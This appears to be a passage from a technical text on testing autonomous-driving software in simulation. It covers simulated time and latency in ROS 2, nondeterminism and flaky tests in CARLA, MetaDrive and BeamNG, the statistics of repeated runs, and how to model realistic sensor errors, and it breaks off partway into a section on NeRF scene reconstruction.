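In ROS 2, one program, usually the simulator, publishes the time on a topic called `/clock`. Each of the other programs has a setting called `use_sim_time`. If it is on, ROS 2 gives the program the latest time from `/clock`. If it is off, as it would be in the car, ROS 2 gives the program the computer's time. *Clock and Time* (Foote, 2018) describes this design, which lets the same code run in simulation and in the car.

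Programmers still have to allow for things that a normal clock never does. The time is zero until the first clock message arrives. It can stand still when somebody pauses the simulation, so a tracker that divides by the time since its last calculation may divide by zero. It can also jump backwards when somebody restarts a recording, and the software then has to discard any stored data with later timestamps.

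A single call to the ROS 2 function `create_wall_timer()` bypasses this arrangement, because the function always uses the wall clock, whatever the setting. If a test runs at ten times real speed, a control loop that uses this function to run 50 times per second will run only five times per simulated second. Project Chrono's developers call this the most common cause of timing differences between simulation and reality.

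Even with the right calls, the clock is slightly out of date, because its messages take time to arrive. Foote points out that the error grows with the network delay and the speed of the simulation. If a clock message takes 2 milliseconds and the test runs at ten times real speed, the receiving program is 20 simulated milliseconds behind. A tracker should therefore calculate intervals from the timestamps on the sensor data, which do not change in transit.

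A shared clock also does not determine the order in which programs handle messages. Suppose a camera program and a lidar program each send the fusion program a message stamped 3.05 seconds. The operating system may run the camera program first in one test and the lidar program first in the next. Both timestamps are correct, but the fusion program handles the messages in the order they arrive, and its result may depend on that order. The order has more chances to change when messages pass through several programs.

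This can also be dangerous on the road. Teper and colleagues report that Bateni and colleagues showed messages could arrive in an unsafe order in Autoware.Auto, an earlier version of Autoware. If a car has to stop and then reverse, but the reverse command takes effect first, the car may try to reverse at high speed.

Running the simulator and the software in lockstep does not control the order in which the software's programs run. Sagmeister and colleagues make this point about Gazebo, a robot simulator that can pause until the software is ready. The pause only keeps the sensor data in step. Their library puts all the programs into one process and runs their *callbacks*, the functions that respond to messages and timers, one at a time. It advances the clock only when no callback is left to run.

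Under this method, a callback that waits for an answer from another program blocks the whole test, because the other program cannot run in the meantime. Two programs that keep triggering each other without any delay stop simulated time from advancing.

### What lockstep hides

In lockstep, the simulated clock stops while the software computes, so a planner that takes ten seconds to produce a plan drives exactly as well as one that produces the same plan in ten milliseconds.

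Suppose the ego vehicle can brake at 5 metres per second squared and is travelling at 15 metres per second when a pedestrian appears 24 metres ahead. It needs 22.5 metres to stop, so in lockstep it stops with 1.5 metres to spare. In a real car, the same software might take 0.2 seconds to get from the camera image to the brake command. The car travels 3 metres in that time, which leaves 21 metres for braking, so it hits the pedestrian at about 14 km/h.

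In a study of repeatability, Sagmeister and colleagues ran KISS-ICP, a program that works out a vehicle's path from lidar scans, on a recorded drive. In ordinary ROS 2, it lost track of the path completely on a small ARM processor that was too slow to keep up with the scans. With their library, which stops the clock while the program computes, it gave identical results on every processor they tested. Regression tests need this consistency, but it would mislead anyone trying to decide whether the small processor was fast enough for the car.

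Caroline's team measured the code's running time separately, in a profiling step of their automated build. A check like this can catch a planner that has become too slow, but it cannot show how the delay affects the driving.

### Putting the delay back

The simplest way to include the delay is to run the simulation at real speed without waiting for the software. Project Chrono's guide explains that if the software computes for 50 milliseconds, the simulated vehicle then moves for 50 milliseconds in the meantime, as a real robot would. This works only if the test computer is about as fast as the car's. If the software cannot keep up, the guide recommends running the simulation more slowly, but this also shortens the simulated delay. At half of real speed, the vehicle moves for only 25 milliseconds of simulated time during 50 milliseconds of computing, which is realistic only if the test computer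 is half as fast as the car's.

*Pylot* (Gog, Kalra and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to keep lockstep and include the delay. Pylot is an open-source driving system built for studying the trade-off between fast and accurate software. It runs CARLA in lockstep, with more than 200 steps per simulated second, and measures how long the software takes to process each set of sensor data. It then holds the command back until the simulated clock reaches the time of the sensor data plus the measured computing time. If the data is from 3.000 seconds and computing takes 120 milliseconds, the car keeps following its old command until 3.120 seconds. The short steps keep the timing error below 5 milliseconds, in which a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 10 centimetres.

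Pylot's developers first used simulated driving to measure how delay affects perception. They compared a detector's output with the world as it was when the detector finished, instead of the world in the image it had analysed. At 20 metres per second, a delay of 35 milliseconds halved the average precision of a perfect pedestrian detector, because the pedestrians were no longer where the detector had found them. With a delay of 20 milliseconds, the median score was still perfect at 10 metres per second but fell to zero at 40. At high driving speeds, fast but less accurate detectors scored better than slower, more accurate ones.

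*Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) had already combined speed and accuracy in a single score. Gog and colleagues object that such scores do not measure how the delay affects the driving. A tracker or prediction program later in the pipeline may correct for much of the delay by estimating how far the pedestrian has moved.

They therefore also tested whole drives. In their scenario, a person steps out from behind a truck 20 metres ahead, and the car has to swerve. They ran three planning methods, each in a fast configuration and a slow one that searched more finely for a good path, and gave them ground truth so that perception could not affect the result. The 99th-percentile computing time ranged from 15 to 760 milliseconds across the six configurations. At 16 metres per second, three of the six avoided the collision. Configurations with short computing times generally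 did better, because a car at that speed travels 12 metres in 760 milliseconds, more than half the distance to the person.

Measured delays vary from run to run and with the load on the test computer. More recent methods instead use *modelled* delays, which the developers set in advance. Sagmeister and colleagues' library lets a program compute while the clock is stopped, then holds back its message for a set amount of simulated time. Developers can use this to test how the car would drive if the detector took 80 milliseconds instead of 120, before anyone has made it faster. The delay also prevents two programs that trigger each other from stopping the clock indefinitely.

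Huang and colleagues fix the times at which each component reads its inputs and sends its outputs. In their example, a camera takes an image every 10 milliseconds and a planner runs every 20. An image taken at 20 milliseconds reaches the detector at 30. The detector has a modelled delay of 25 milliseconds and its message takes another 4, so the result arrives at 59 milliseconds, in time for the planner's run at 60. This arrival time stays the same however long the test computer takes to run the detection.

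With a detector delay of 27 milliseconds, the result would arrive at 61 milliseconds, too late for the planner's current run, which would use the result from the previous image instead. An error of 2 milliseconds in a modelled delay can therefore make the planner's data 10 milliseconds older. The planner would never use the late result, because a newer one would arrive at 71 milliseconds, before the planner's next run at 80.

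Fixed moments also help speed up tests, because the simulator can determine in advance which computations need which results. Huang and colleagues' simulator starts each computation as soon as its inputs are ready, even if others with an earlier simulated time have not yet run. Simulating 10 seconds of 64 vehicles running the Autoware-like benchmark took 228 seconds when the computations ran one at a time, and 1.0 second on 256 processor cores. With one vehicle, however, an average of only 3.7 computations could run at once, and four cores were enough to reach the maximum simulation speed. Teams that test one vehicle at a time will usually gain more by running many tests in parallel.

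The right length for a modelled delay is less obvious. Teper and colleagues suggest the longest delay developers have observed, which makes the timing predictable but means the software always works with older data. The average delay gives fresher data, but when the same schedule controls a real system, some messages will arrive late, and the software must detect and handle them. It makes sense to try both in simulation, since a car that avoids the pedestrian with the average delay may hit them with the longest.

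A fixed delay doesn't account for the limit on how many images a slow computer can process. In Huang and colleagues' example, images arrive every 10 milliseconds. If the detector kept one processor core busy for 25 milliseconds per image, it would fall further and further behind or have to skip images, which is the kind of problem that made KISS-ICP fail on the small processor. The simulation would still deliver every result on schedule. Developers therefore also have to measure how many images per second the car's computer can process, and drop the rest in the simulation.

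### Real hardware and real time

When a test includes the car's own control unit, the harness usually can't control the clock, because the unit and the devices connected to it have their own clocks, which keep running while the simulator computes. Suppose a brake controller is supposed to receive a message every 20 milliseconds and reports a fault after 100 milliseconds without one. If the simulator pauses for 150 milliseconds to render a complicated scene, the controller reports a fault that has nothing to do with the driving software. If the simulator ran at ten times real speed, it would need ten messages in the time the unit takes to send one.

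Some programs can't run entirely on simulated time. Foote explains that programs dealing with hardware timeouts need *steady time*, a ROS 2 clock that ignores the simulation. According to the documentation of ros2-client, a library for writing ROS 2 programs, steady time cannot be simulated.

The simulator therefore has to finish every step on time, not just on average. If it computes nineteen 50-millisecond steps in 30 milliseconds each and the twentieth in 80, the average is only 32.5 milliseconds, but one set of sensor data is 30 milliseconds late. The harness should record every late step, so that nobody mistakes a slow simulator for a fault in the car. Tests also take as long as the drives they simulate. A thousand one-minute drives take almost 17 hours on one control unit, too long for a nightly run.

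Sagmeister and colleagues, however, ran their tests in simulated time on an ARM processor of a kind common in small devices, since nothing connected to it depended on real time. A virtual control unit can also pause, because it is software. But in both cases, stopping the clock hides how long the software takes to run, and measuring that time is often the reason for testing on the car's own computer.

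## Making repeated runs give the same result

A test is *deterministic* if it gives exactly the same output whenever the inputs and the starting state are the same. Programmers rely on this when debugging. If a simulated car hits a cyclist before a fix and misses the cyclist after it, a programmer using a nondeterministic test cannot tell whether the fix worked or the run went differently by chance. A *flaky test* sometimes passes and sometimes fails even though neither the software nor the scenario has changed. Lockstep removes one cause of flakiness, but many others remain.

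### Randomness with a seed

Some variation between runs is deliberate. A simulator may drop weak lidar points at random to imitate interference, or use probabilities taken from real traffic to decide whether other drivers brake or change lanes. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, argue that such randomness should always depend on an explicit *seed*, the number from which a program calculates its sequence of random numbers. Testers can then reuse a seed to repeat a test exactly or change it to get a new variation.

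Setting one random seed rarely controls all the randomness in a simulator. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) had to fix CARLA's background traffic seed, the starting states and timing of its traffic lights, and the model of every other car, which CARLA otherwise picks at random. CARLA and BeamNG, the study's other simulator, also added random noise to every camera image, which may have made some tests flaky.

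Runs with the same seed can also differ if several parts of the simulator draw from the same random sequence. Suppose a pedestrian and a truck each need a random number, and the pedestrian's code usually runs first. If the truck's code runs first instead, the two swap numbers and both behave differently. Giving each road user its own sequence prevents this. Adding a car to the scenario then doesn't change the random numbers the others get.

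### Sources of unintended variation

A swap like that can happen because a simulator runs many parallel *threads*, and the operating system may run them in a different order each time. Messages between programs can change order for the same reason. In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) explain that game engines such as Unreal, which CARLA runs on, are designed to favor speed over repeatability because players do not need the same actions to have exactly the same result.

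Rounding alone doesn't make repeated runs differ, though people often blame it. Computers store most decimal fractions inexactly, so adding 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001. Chance and colleagues point out that this error is repeatable. The same program on the same hardware produces it every time, as long as it does the additions in the same order. If it adds 0.2 and 0.3 first, it gets 0.6. Because of rounding, changing the order can change the result, but something else has to change the order.

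Graphics processors often make repeated runs of the same test give different results. They add up long lists of numbers in thousands of parallel threads, and the order of the additions can depend on which thread finishes first. A neural network may then compute slightly different steering angles from the same image. Developers can prevent this by choosing routines that fix the order, but these are often slower. Different compiler settings can also change the order.

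Variable time steps make the result depend on the computer's speed. Other programs on the same computer compete with the simulator for processor time, which changes the timing of its threads. Rare memory errors may also affect very long test campaigns, though server memory usually corrects them.

Path search is a less obvious source of differences between runs. Game engines usually plan pedestrians' routes with A*, an algorithm that always explores the most promising point next. When two points are equally promising, the program needs a rule for choosing between them. Chance and colleagues conclude from the documentation and source code that CARLA can be expected to break such ties consistently. However, an update to other software on the computer could still change the order in which the program stores the points, which could change the route.

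### How much CARLA varied

Chance and colleagues measured the variation between repeated runs of six simple tests at a T-junction. They ran each test 1,000 times in CARLA, in lockstep with a fixed step of 0.05 seconds. The cars followed prescribed points 10 centimetres apart, and the pedestrians used A* to find their way between similar points. Other programs loaded the processor and graphics card at levels from 0 to 95%.

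The researchers recorded every position each tenth of a second and calculated how far the runs spread around their average. The table gives the largest standard deviation for any road user at any moment:

| Test | All runs | At most 75% load, before any collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
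| A car hits a pedestrian | 59 cm | Practically zero |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | Practically zero | Practically zero |

The researchers had set a tolerance of 1 centimetre in advance for differences between repeated runs. With a tolerance of 1 metre, a test could not distinguish a collision from a near miss, and a tolerance of a billionth of a millimetre would reject harmless differences. CARLA stayed within 1 centimetre in all six tests only if the load was 75% or less and the researchers ignored everything after a collision.

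The pedestrians' routes barely varied, so path search was evidently not the cause. Collisions caused the most variation between runs, and they also affected road users that were not involved. About five seconds after one car hit the pedestrian, the path of a second car that had touched nothing began to vary. A harness should therefore stop the test at the first collision, or at least disregard whatever follows.

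Giving the simulator priority over other programs reduced the effect of load but did not remove it. Tying the simulator to one processor core gave only about a 2% improvement. In earlier experiments with Unreal, the engine's settings for more deterministic behaviour made no significant difference. The practical remedy is to run fewer tests at once on each computer, which makes every test more expensive.

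The 75% limit applies to one computer and to CARLA 0.9.6, an old version. For other systems, Chance and colleagues recommend measuring the variation in five stages:

1. Design short tests with scripted movements, including collisions and every type of road user that the real tests will contain. Choose the tolerance from what the validators have to distinguish.
2. Fix the simulator's time step, seeds and version, and turn on lockstep.
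3. Check the computer's memory, then vary one outside influence at a time, such as the load.
4. Repeat each test, increasing the number of runs tenfold at a time until the largest deviation no longer seems likely to exceed the tolerance. Log the load along with the positions.
5. Compare the largest deviation with the tolerance, and restrict whichever influences push it over the limit.

The fifth stage uses the largest deviation because an average would hide a single bad run.

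These experiments did not include driving software. A scripted car that starts 1 centimetre further left stays about 1 centimetre further left, but the same shift might make driving software swerve instead of brake. Chance and colleagues recommend treating the software as a separate source of variation. A simple test is to feed it the same recording twice and compare the commands it produces.

### How many repeats are enough

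In a pilot experiment, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and three deviated by more than about 10 centimetres. If each run has a 0.3% chance of deviating, the probability that 100 repeats all look identical is

0.997^100 ≈ 0.74.

A team that repeated the test 100 times would therefore miss the problem about three times out of four. With 1,000 repeats, the chance of missing it falls to 5%. As a rule of thumb, a team needs about 3/*p* repeats to have a 95% chance of catching a problem that occurs in a fraction *p* of runs.

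The same arithmetic shows how little an unbroken series of passes proves. The table gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, after a test has passed every time:

| Runs, all passed | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

### Flaky tests with driving software in control

Osikowicz and colleagues measured how often variation between runs changes a test's outcome when driving software controls the car. In CARLA, they ran TransFuser++, an end-to-end driving model, on the 220 scenarios of the public benchmark Bench2Drive. Each scenario is about 150 metres long and contains one dangerous event, such as a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, they ran a small neural network on 1,000 randomly generated roads. They ran every scenario ten times and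 counted the collisions and other violations. They called a scenario flaky if any of these counts differed between runs.

In CARLA, 96 of the 220 scenarios (43.6%) were flaky, compared with only 3 in 1,000 in MetaDrive. The two experiments also used different driving software and scenarios, so the simulators may not account for the whole difference.

The CARLA figure counts a scenario as flaky if the car collides once in some runs and twice in others, even though it fails every time. The figure is therefore not exactly the share of scenarios that switched between pass and fail. Ten runs also miss many occasional failures. A scenario with a 10% chance of failing each run has about a 35% chance of passing all ten.

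To find the causes, Osikowicz and colleagues compared the sensor data and commands from two runs of each scenario, step by step, and looked for the first difference. In CARLA, the runs differed in all 220 scenarios. In 217 of them, the first difference appeared in the first three sets of sensor data, within about a tenth of a simulated second. The researchers conclude that the usual cause lies in how CARLA sets up a scenario. In MetaDrive, they compared runs of 1,500 scenarios and found differences in 71. The first difference appeared in the first two sets of sensor data in 58 of these, and in the driving software's commands in 9.

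This method finds only the earliest cause in each scenario. If CARLA's developers fixed the set-up, other causes might appear later in the run. The CARLA results also provide little evidence about the driving software, because the software received identical inputs for at most two steps in nearly every scenario.

The study's measure of similarity makes CARLA look less repeatable than it is, because it multiplies together the similarities of all the sensor data and commands so far. Similarity between CARLA runs fell below 10% within 12 simulated seconds, whereas in MetaDrive it was still 95.4% after two minutes. But 12 seconds contain 480 of these factors, so even if each were 0.995, the product would be 9%.

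In CARLA, the number of violations varied most for the requirements to keep up with the surrounding traffic and to avoid hitting other vehicles, with average standard deviations of 0.47 and 0.32 respectively across the 96 flaky scenarios. Both requirements depend on what other cars do. In one motorway scenario, another car sometimes pulled ahead before cutting in, which caused a severe collision. In other runs it cut in when it was further back, and the ego vehicle had a lighter collision and finished the drive.

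For every other requirement the average was 0.06 or less, and Osikowicz and colleagues consider these requirements reliably testable. That seems too generous. The standard deviation for pedestrian collisions was 0.63 in the worst scenario, and the average is presumably close to zero because many of the scenarios contain no pedestrian the car could hit.

Sometimes a simulator reports different results for the same drive. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) describe a car that drove through a street barrier in all ten runs, while CARLA reported between zero and five collisions. They suspect a fault in the collision sensor. The newer version of CARLA used in their later study also has a known problem with collision detection, which may explain some of the variation in collisions in that study.

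That 2025 study found 40 of 128 scenarios (31.3%) flaky in CARLA and none of 200 in MetaDrive. The two studies used different versions and scenarios, so the rise from 31.3% to 43.6% does not show that CARLA has become less repeatable. The change for MetaDrive is more important, as Osikowicz and colleagues had called it fully deterministic. If 3 in 1,000 scenarios are flaky, a sample of 200 has a 55% chance of containing none, so the earlier result could easily have been luck.

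The earlier study found no differences between the vehicles' paths in MetaDrive across 200 scenarios. Chance does not explain this, because about nine scenarios should have differed at the later study's rate of 71 in 1,500. The later study may have been more sensitive because it compared sensor data and commands instead of paths. In 2025, the researchers also had to reset MetaDrive explicitly before each scenario, because it did not start properly when they ran several in a row. Doing the same is a sensible precaution for anyone using MetaDrive, especially as most of the later differences appeared at the start of a run.

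Osikowicz and colleagues advise testers to assume that a simulator can be flaky, use its latest release, run any determinism tests that come with it, and copy the settings from those tests. They also recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each before the main experiment, which takes 25 hours if each run takes five minutes. If the results vary, they advise testers to repeat every scenario in the main experiment too and compare the results statistically. Ten runs are enough to reveal a badly flaky set-up, but not a problem as rare as the one in the pilot experiment above.

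### The same problem in other set-ups

Amini and colleagues found that flakiness depends heavily on the combination of simulator, driving software and task. They ran 1,000 random tests ten times each in four set-ups, and 100 tests in the slower TransFuser set-up. The table shows how many tests passed in some runs and failed in others:

| Simulator and driving software | Staying in lane | Keeping away from other vehicles |
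|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | 6% | 7% |
| CARLA, Pylot | 1% | 6% |
| CARLA, TransFuser | 40% | 4% |
| BeamNG, built-in autopilot | 67% | 74% |
| BeamNG, built-in autopilot, empty single-lane road | 1% | Not tested |

The last two rows use the same simulator and autopilot, but flakiness on the lane-keeping requirement almost disappeared when there was no traffic, parked cars or junction. Simple scenarios therefore give more consistent results, but they also test less.

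Amini and colleagues suggest that modular software such as Pylot is less flaky than an end-to-end model such as TransFuser, because a separate controller can smooth out small errors. The lane-keeping results fit this explanation, but the results for other vehicles do not.

Two of the researchers also watched videos of 40 flaky tests. The simulation broke the laws of physics in only one of them, when the streets disappeared beneath the car. In 28, the runs differed in ways that could happen on a real road. Discarding strange-looking runs would therefore remove little of the flakiness.

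### Reruns and pass rates

Many software teams automatically repeat a failed test and accept it if it passes on a later attempt. This is dangerous for driving software, because a test that fails 30% of the time has a 97% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, so the rule would almost always hide a serious fault.

Counting the worst run instead reveals more failures. In the Pylot set-up, Amini and colleagues found that 19 of 1,000 tests failed to keep away from other vehicles when each ran once, and 66 failed when each ran ten times and the worst run counted. The same computing could have run 10,000 different tests once each, which would have found about 190 failures at the single-run rate. Rerunning tests is therefore a less effective way to find failures than running new scenarios, but a better way to judge a scenario that matters.

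Reporting a pass rate with a confidence interval keeps more of the information. If a test passes 9 of 10 runs, the 95% interval for its true pass rate is about 60% to 98%. With 90 passes in 100 runs, it narrows to between 83% and 94%. Comparing two versions of the software takes even more runs. A team needs roughly 430 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the pass rate from 95% to 90%. These figures assume that the runs are independent, but a hundred runs on one overloaded computer may all be affected by the same delay.

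For nightly tests, it makes sense to run each scenario once and repeat only those whose result has changed. The team should record every failure, even if the repeats pass, and compare the pass rate with that of the previous version on the same computer. If the old version failed as often, the latest change is probably not the cause, but the failure still needs an explanation. Faults in the test harness should be reported to its developers. If small differences in traffic determine whether the car hits somebody, the driving software has too little safety margin, because real traffic also varies from drive to drive.

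Saving the software's inputs during every run also helps. If the software is deterministic, programmers can replay the inputs from a failed run and get the same wrong command, even if the simulator never produces that run again.

### Predicting which tests are flaky

Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise flaky tests from the scenario's settings and the scores of a single run, such as the shortest distance to another car. A test counted as flaky if these scores varied noticeably between runs, even if the variation did not change a pass into a fail. The classifiers' F1 scores ranged from 82 to 96% in three set-ups. For Pylot, the classifier found 76% of the flaky tests, and 92% of the tests it flagged were flaky. Running each test twice and comparing the scores found 44% of the flaky tests, and running each test four times found 70%.

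The researchers then used classifiers to decide which tests to repeat, up to ten runs. For Pylot, this took 3,631 simulations, compared with 7,391 for a rule that repeated tests as long as their scores differed noticeably. The two methods found failures of about equal severity. For BeamNG, however, the classifiers needed slightly more simulations than the rule.

Generating the training data for Pylot took 10,000 runs of 5.6 minutes each, about 39 days of computing on one machine, and the classifiers saved 3,760 runs. The method therefore saves computing time overall only if a team uses the same classifiers many times. Each pair of simulator and driving software also needs its own classifiers, and a major change to the software may well require retraining them.

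### Asking a second simulator

Another approach is to trust a failure only if it occurs in more than one simulator. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, built a search program, MultiSim, that runs every scenario in two simulators and favours those that cause failures in both. They tested it on lane-keeping software with three simulators. They reran each failing scenario that MultiSim found five times in the third simulator and counted the failure as valid only if it occurred every time.

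On average, 70% of the failures MultiSim found were valid, compared with 47% for searches that used one simulator. Much of this difference may come from how the researchers checked the failures. To count as valid, a failure found with a single simulator had to recur in two others, whereas one found by MultiSim had to recur in only one. If each additional simulator confirmed 70% of failures, 49% would pass two checks, which is close to the 47% for single-simulator searches.

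Running every scenario in two simulators roughly doubles the computing if they are equally fast. Keeping only the failures that occur in both can also discard real faults. If only one simulator models a wet road properly, a skid that occurs only in that simulator may be the more realistic result. In the *SimFusion* experiments, which used a simple and a detailed simulator, at most about a quarter of the failures found in either one also occurred in the other, so requiring agreement would have discarded most of them.

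### Shrinking a test that fails only sometimes

Programmers often simplify a failing test before looking for the fault. *Delta debugging* does this automatically. It removes part of the test, for example the first half of the drive, and runs the rest. If the failure still occurs, it continues with the shorter test. Otherwise, it puts some of the removed part back. With a flaky test, a single pass could mean that the removed part was needed to cause the failure, or that the failure did not occur this time by chance.

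*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) adapts delta debugging, a method for shortening failing tests, to tests that fail on some runs and pass on others. The basic version runs every shortened test 30 times, then checks statistically whether it fails about as often as the original and in the same way. If shortening a test takes ten attempts and each run takes a minute, the whole process takes five hours. A faster version runs each shortened test once and continues if the test fails in a similar way. It does the 30 runs only if the test passes, or at the end to confirm the result.

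Valle and colleagues tried both versions on software that assigns lifts to passengers and on a small rover that follows a track in the Gazebo simulator. The faster version generally took less time and produced shorter tests. The shortened tests also reproduced the failure more often than the originals. With the faster version, the median reproduction rate was 100% on two of the three rover tracks and above 80% on the third. The researchers suggest that chance differences have less time to build up in a shorter run.

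The method may not work as well for cars. To remove the first half of a drive, the harness has to start in the middle. The rover could begin at a recorded position and heading, but a car must also start at the right speed, as must all the traffic around it. By that point in the drive, the car's software may have been tracking a cyclist for several seconds. If the harness cannot restore that tracking history, the shortened test may fail for a different reason or not fail at all.

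### Repeatable and wrong

Chance and colleagues distinguish precision (agreement between repeated runs) from accuracy (agreement with reality). A simulator that gives a wet road the grip of a dry one will produce the same stopping distance in every run, but that distance will be too short. Similarly, the car that drove through the street barrier did so in all ten runs.

A repeatable test examines only one version of events, even with perfect physics. Suppose a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second clears the car's path by 10 centimetres. A deterministic simulator reports a pass in each of 1,000 runs. But if the pedestrian sets off a tenth of a second later, they are 15 centimetres further back when the car arrives, and it hits them.

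A thousand runs with slightly different starting times, speeds and positions would have revealed this collision. If the test harness generates these variations from a recorded seed, programmers can still repeat any run exactly.

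## Producing the sensor data

If the harness gives the software under test perfect data, the test is easier than any real drive, because real sensors miss objects, measure imprecisely and report things that aren't there. The harness therefore has to produce realistic errors too.

### Object lists with deliberate errors

The simplest method, which Caroline's team used, is to copy the object list from ground truth, leave out objects the sensors could not have covered and make the rest less accurate. The real car's front laser scanners covered 240 degrees to about 60 metres, while its forward lidar reached about 200 metres but covered only 12 degrees. Rauskolb and colleagues report that developers could also shorten the range, add sensor noise and GPS drift, shift objects slightly or make them suddenly disappear. In Basarke and colleagues' design, these errors affected only one vehicle's view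 of the world, so several simulated cars with different sensors could share a scene.

The team produced Caroline's other inputs just as simply. The lane markings that the cameras would normally detect came from a second road map, and developers marked drivable ground by colouring in an image.

Position noise needs some care. Suppose the harness draws a new random error for every report, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, and sends ten reports per second. A tracker that calculates speed from two successive positions then has a speed error of √2 × 0.2 / 0.1 ≈ 2.8 metres per second, so a parked car seems to lurch back and forth at 10 km/h. Perception software usually smooths its output, which makes real errors last longer. A better model carries part of each error over to the next report:

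new error = *a* × old error + √(1 − *a*²) × σ × random number

Here σ is the standard deviation of the position error, the random number comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and *a* sets how slowly the error changes. With *a* = 0.95, the typical position error is still 0.2 metres, but the speed error falls to about 0.6 metres per second.

If GPS drift places the ego vehicle 1 metre too far left, every object its sensors detect will be off by the same amount on the map. The distances between the car and the objects remain correct, but a vehicle in the next lane may seem to straddle the line. The harness should therefore add the same slowly changing offset to all positions. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) warns that simulators often leave out motion sensor drift, GPS errors caused by reflected signals, and delays.

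The day before the Urban Challenge final, the autonomous car Caroline twice failed to leave its start chute in a practice session. Rauskolb and colleagues traced the first failure to a problem reading the road map and the second to jitter in the GPS signal, which had shifted the waiting car's measured position off its planned path. A simulator can reproduce the second fault only if it keeps generating GPS errors while the car is standing still.

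Simulated disappearances also need to last a realistic length of time. If each object has an independent 5% chance of being missing from each report, the chance that it is missing from five particular reports in a row is 0.05⁵, or about one in three million, so a planner that forgets obstacles after half a second would almost never fail the test. Suppose instead that a visible object has a 1% chance of disappearing at each report and a missing one has a 20% chance of returning. Objects are still missing about 5% of the time, but 41% of the gaps last at least five reports.

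To choose these numbers, developers can run the car's perception software on recorded drives for which they know the objects' true positions, and measure how misses and position errors depend on distance, object type and how much of the object is hidden. They can use the same recordings to measure how often the software reports objects that don't exist. The harness should imitate these false reports too.

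An object list reproduces only the errors that developers have thought of. During qualification for the Urban Challenge, Caroline turned off its route at a corner where the road was partly concrete and partly tar. The software had learned the colour of one surface and steered towards ground that looked similar. The team would have needed camera images to find that fault in simulation.

### Laser scanners

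A laser scanner measures the distance to a surface by sending out a pulse of light and timing its return. Berger and Rumpe describe how Hesperia simulated a scanner with a single scan line:

1. The program turned the scenario description into a three-dimensional scene.
2. It placed a virtual camera at each scanner's mounting point.
3. It projected the shape of the scan line into the scene, much as a slide projector would.
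4. The graphics processor calculated the distance from the camera to the first surface the line hit at each point, and stored these distances in the rendered image.
5. The program read the image, converted the distances into points in the scanner's own coordinates and sent them in the scanner's format.

Berger and Rumpe contrast Hesperia's method with *visibility models*, which only check whether an object lies within a sensor's range and viewing angle. Hesperia's method follows the shape of each surface and accounts for objects that hide others. But its five steps produce a distance for every visible surface, however dark, and measure the whole line at the same instant.

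*Ray casting* can correct both simplifications. For every laser pulse, the simulator calculates a straight line from the scanner and finds the first surface it meets. It can then estimate the strength of the returning light, called the *intensity*. For an ordinary matt surface that is larger than the beam,

intensity ∝ reflectivity × cos(angle of the surface) / distance²,

where the angle is zero if the surface faces the scanner. If the returning light is too weak, the simulator drops the point. Suppose a scanner can just detect a white van that reflects 80% of the light at 200 metres. A black car that reflects 10% then disappears beyond 200 × √(0.1 / 0.8) ≈ 71 metres, or beyond 50 metres if its surface is turned by 60 degrees.

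Ray casting also lets the simulator calculate each pulse from the scanner's position at that moment. A spinning lidar typically takes 100 milliseconds per turn, during which a car driving at 20 metres per second moves 2 metres and an oncoming car at the same speed gets 4 metres closer. This distorts the scan, and driving software usually corrects it for the car's own motion. If the harness sends an undistorted scan with normal timestamps, the correction introduces an error that would not occur on the road. To avoid this, the simulator has to calculate where everything was between its time steps.

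### Cameras and radar

Hesperia simulated a camera by rendering the scene and reading the image back from the graphics processor. An image made this way is sharp, evenly exposed and free of lens distortion. A real wide-angle lens bends straight lines, and automatic exposure takes a moment to adjust when the car leaves a dark tunnel. Most cameras also have a *rolling shutter*, which records the image row by row. If recording all the rows takes 30 milliseconds, a truck crossing at 15 metres per second moves 45 centimetres between the first row and the last, so its vertical edges look slanted.

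*ZYT-World* (2026) recommends that simulated cameras match the production car's in number, projection, calibration, resolution and pixel statistics. Otherwise, the driving software may make perception errors unrelated to the scenario.

Radar is harder to simulate because many surfaces reflect radio waves like mirrors. Suppose a car is 30 metres ahead and a metal guard rail runs 3 metres to the right of both vehicles. Some of the signal travels to the car and back by way of the rail, so a "ghost" car also appears in the radar data, 6 metres to the right of the real one. The ghost moves at nearly the same speed as the real car, so it is difficult for a tracker to reject. To reproduce this, a simulator has to follow the signal through several reflections and model how strongly each material reflects it. The strength of an echo can also change a lot when the car ahead turns slightly.

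In general, effects that depend on geometry are easier to simulate than effects that depend on materials, dirt or weather, because a scene description seldom contains enough information about those:

| Sensor | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | Range, hidden objects, distortion from the car's motion | Spray, fog, exhaust, wet or mirror-like surfaces |
| Camera | Lens shape, rolling shutter, simple image noise | Dirt and raindrops on the lens, glare, flickering LED lights |
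| Radar | Distance and speed of a car in plain view | Ghosts, changes in echo strength |

### Scenes rebuilt from recorded drives

Artists can build a detailed virtual city by hand, but this is slow, and the result often looks different from real camera images. Since about 2020, researchers have instead developed programs that rebuild a street from the sensor recordings of a real drive.

A *neural radiance field* (NeRF) is a learned function that gives the colour and density of every point in a scene. To calculate one pixel, the program follows a ray from the camera through the scene and adds up the colours along it:

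pixel colour = *T*₁α₁*c*₁ + *T*₂α₂*c*₂ + …

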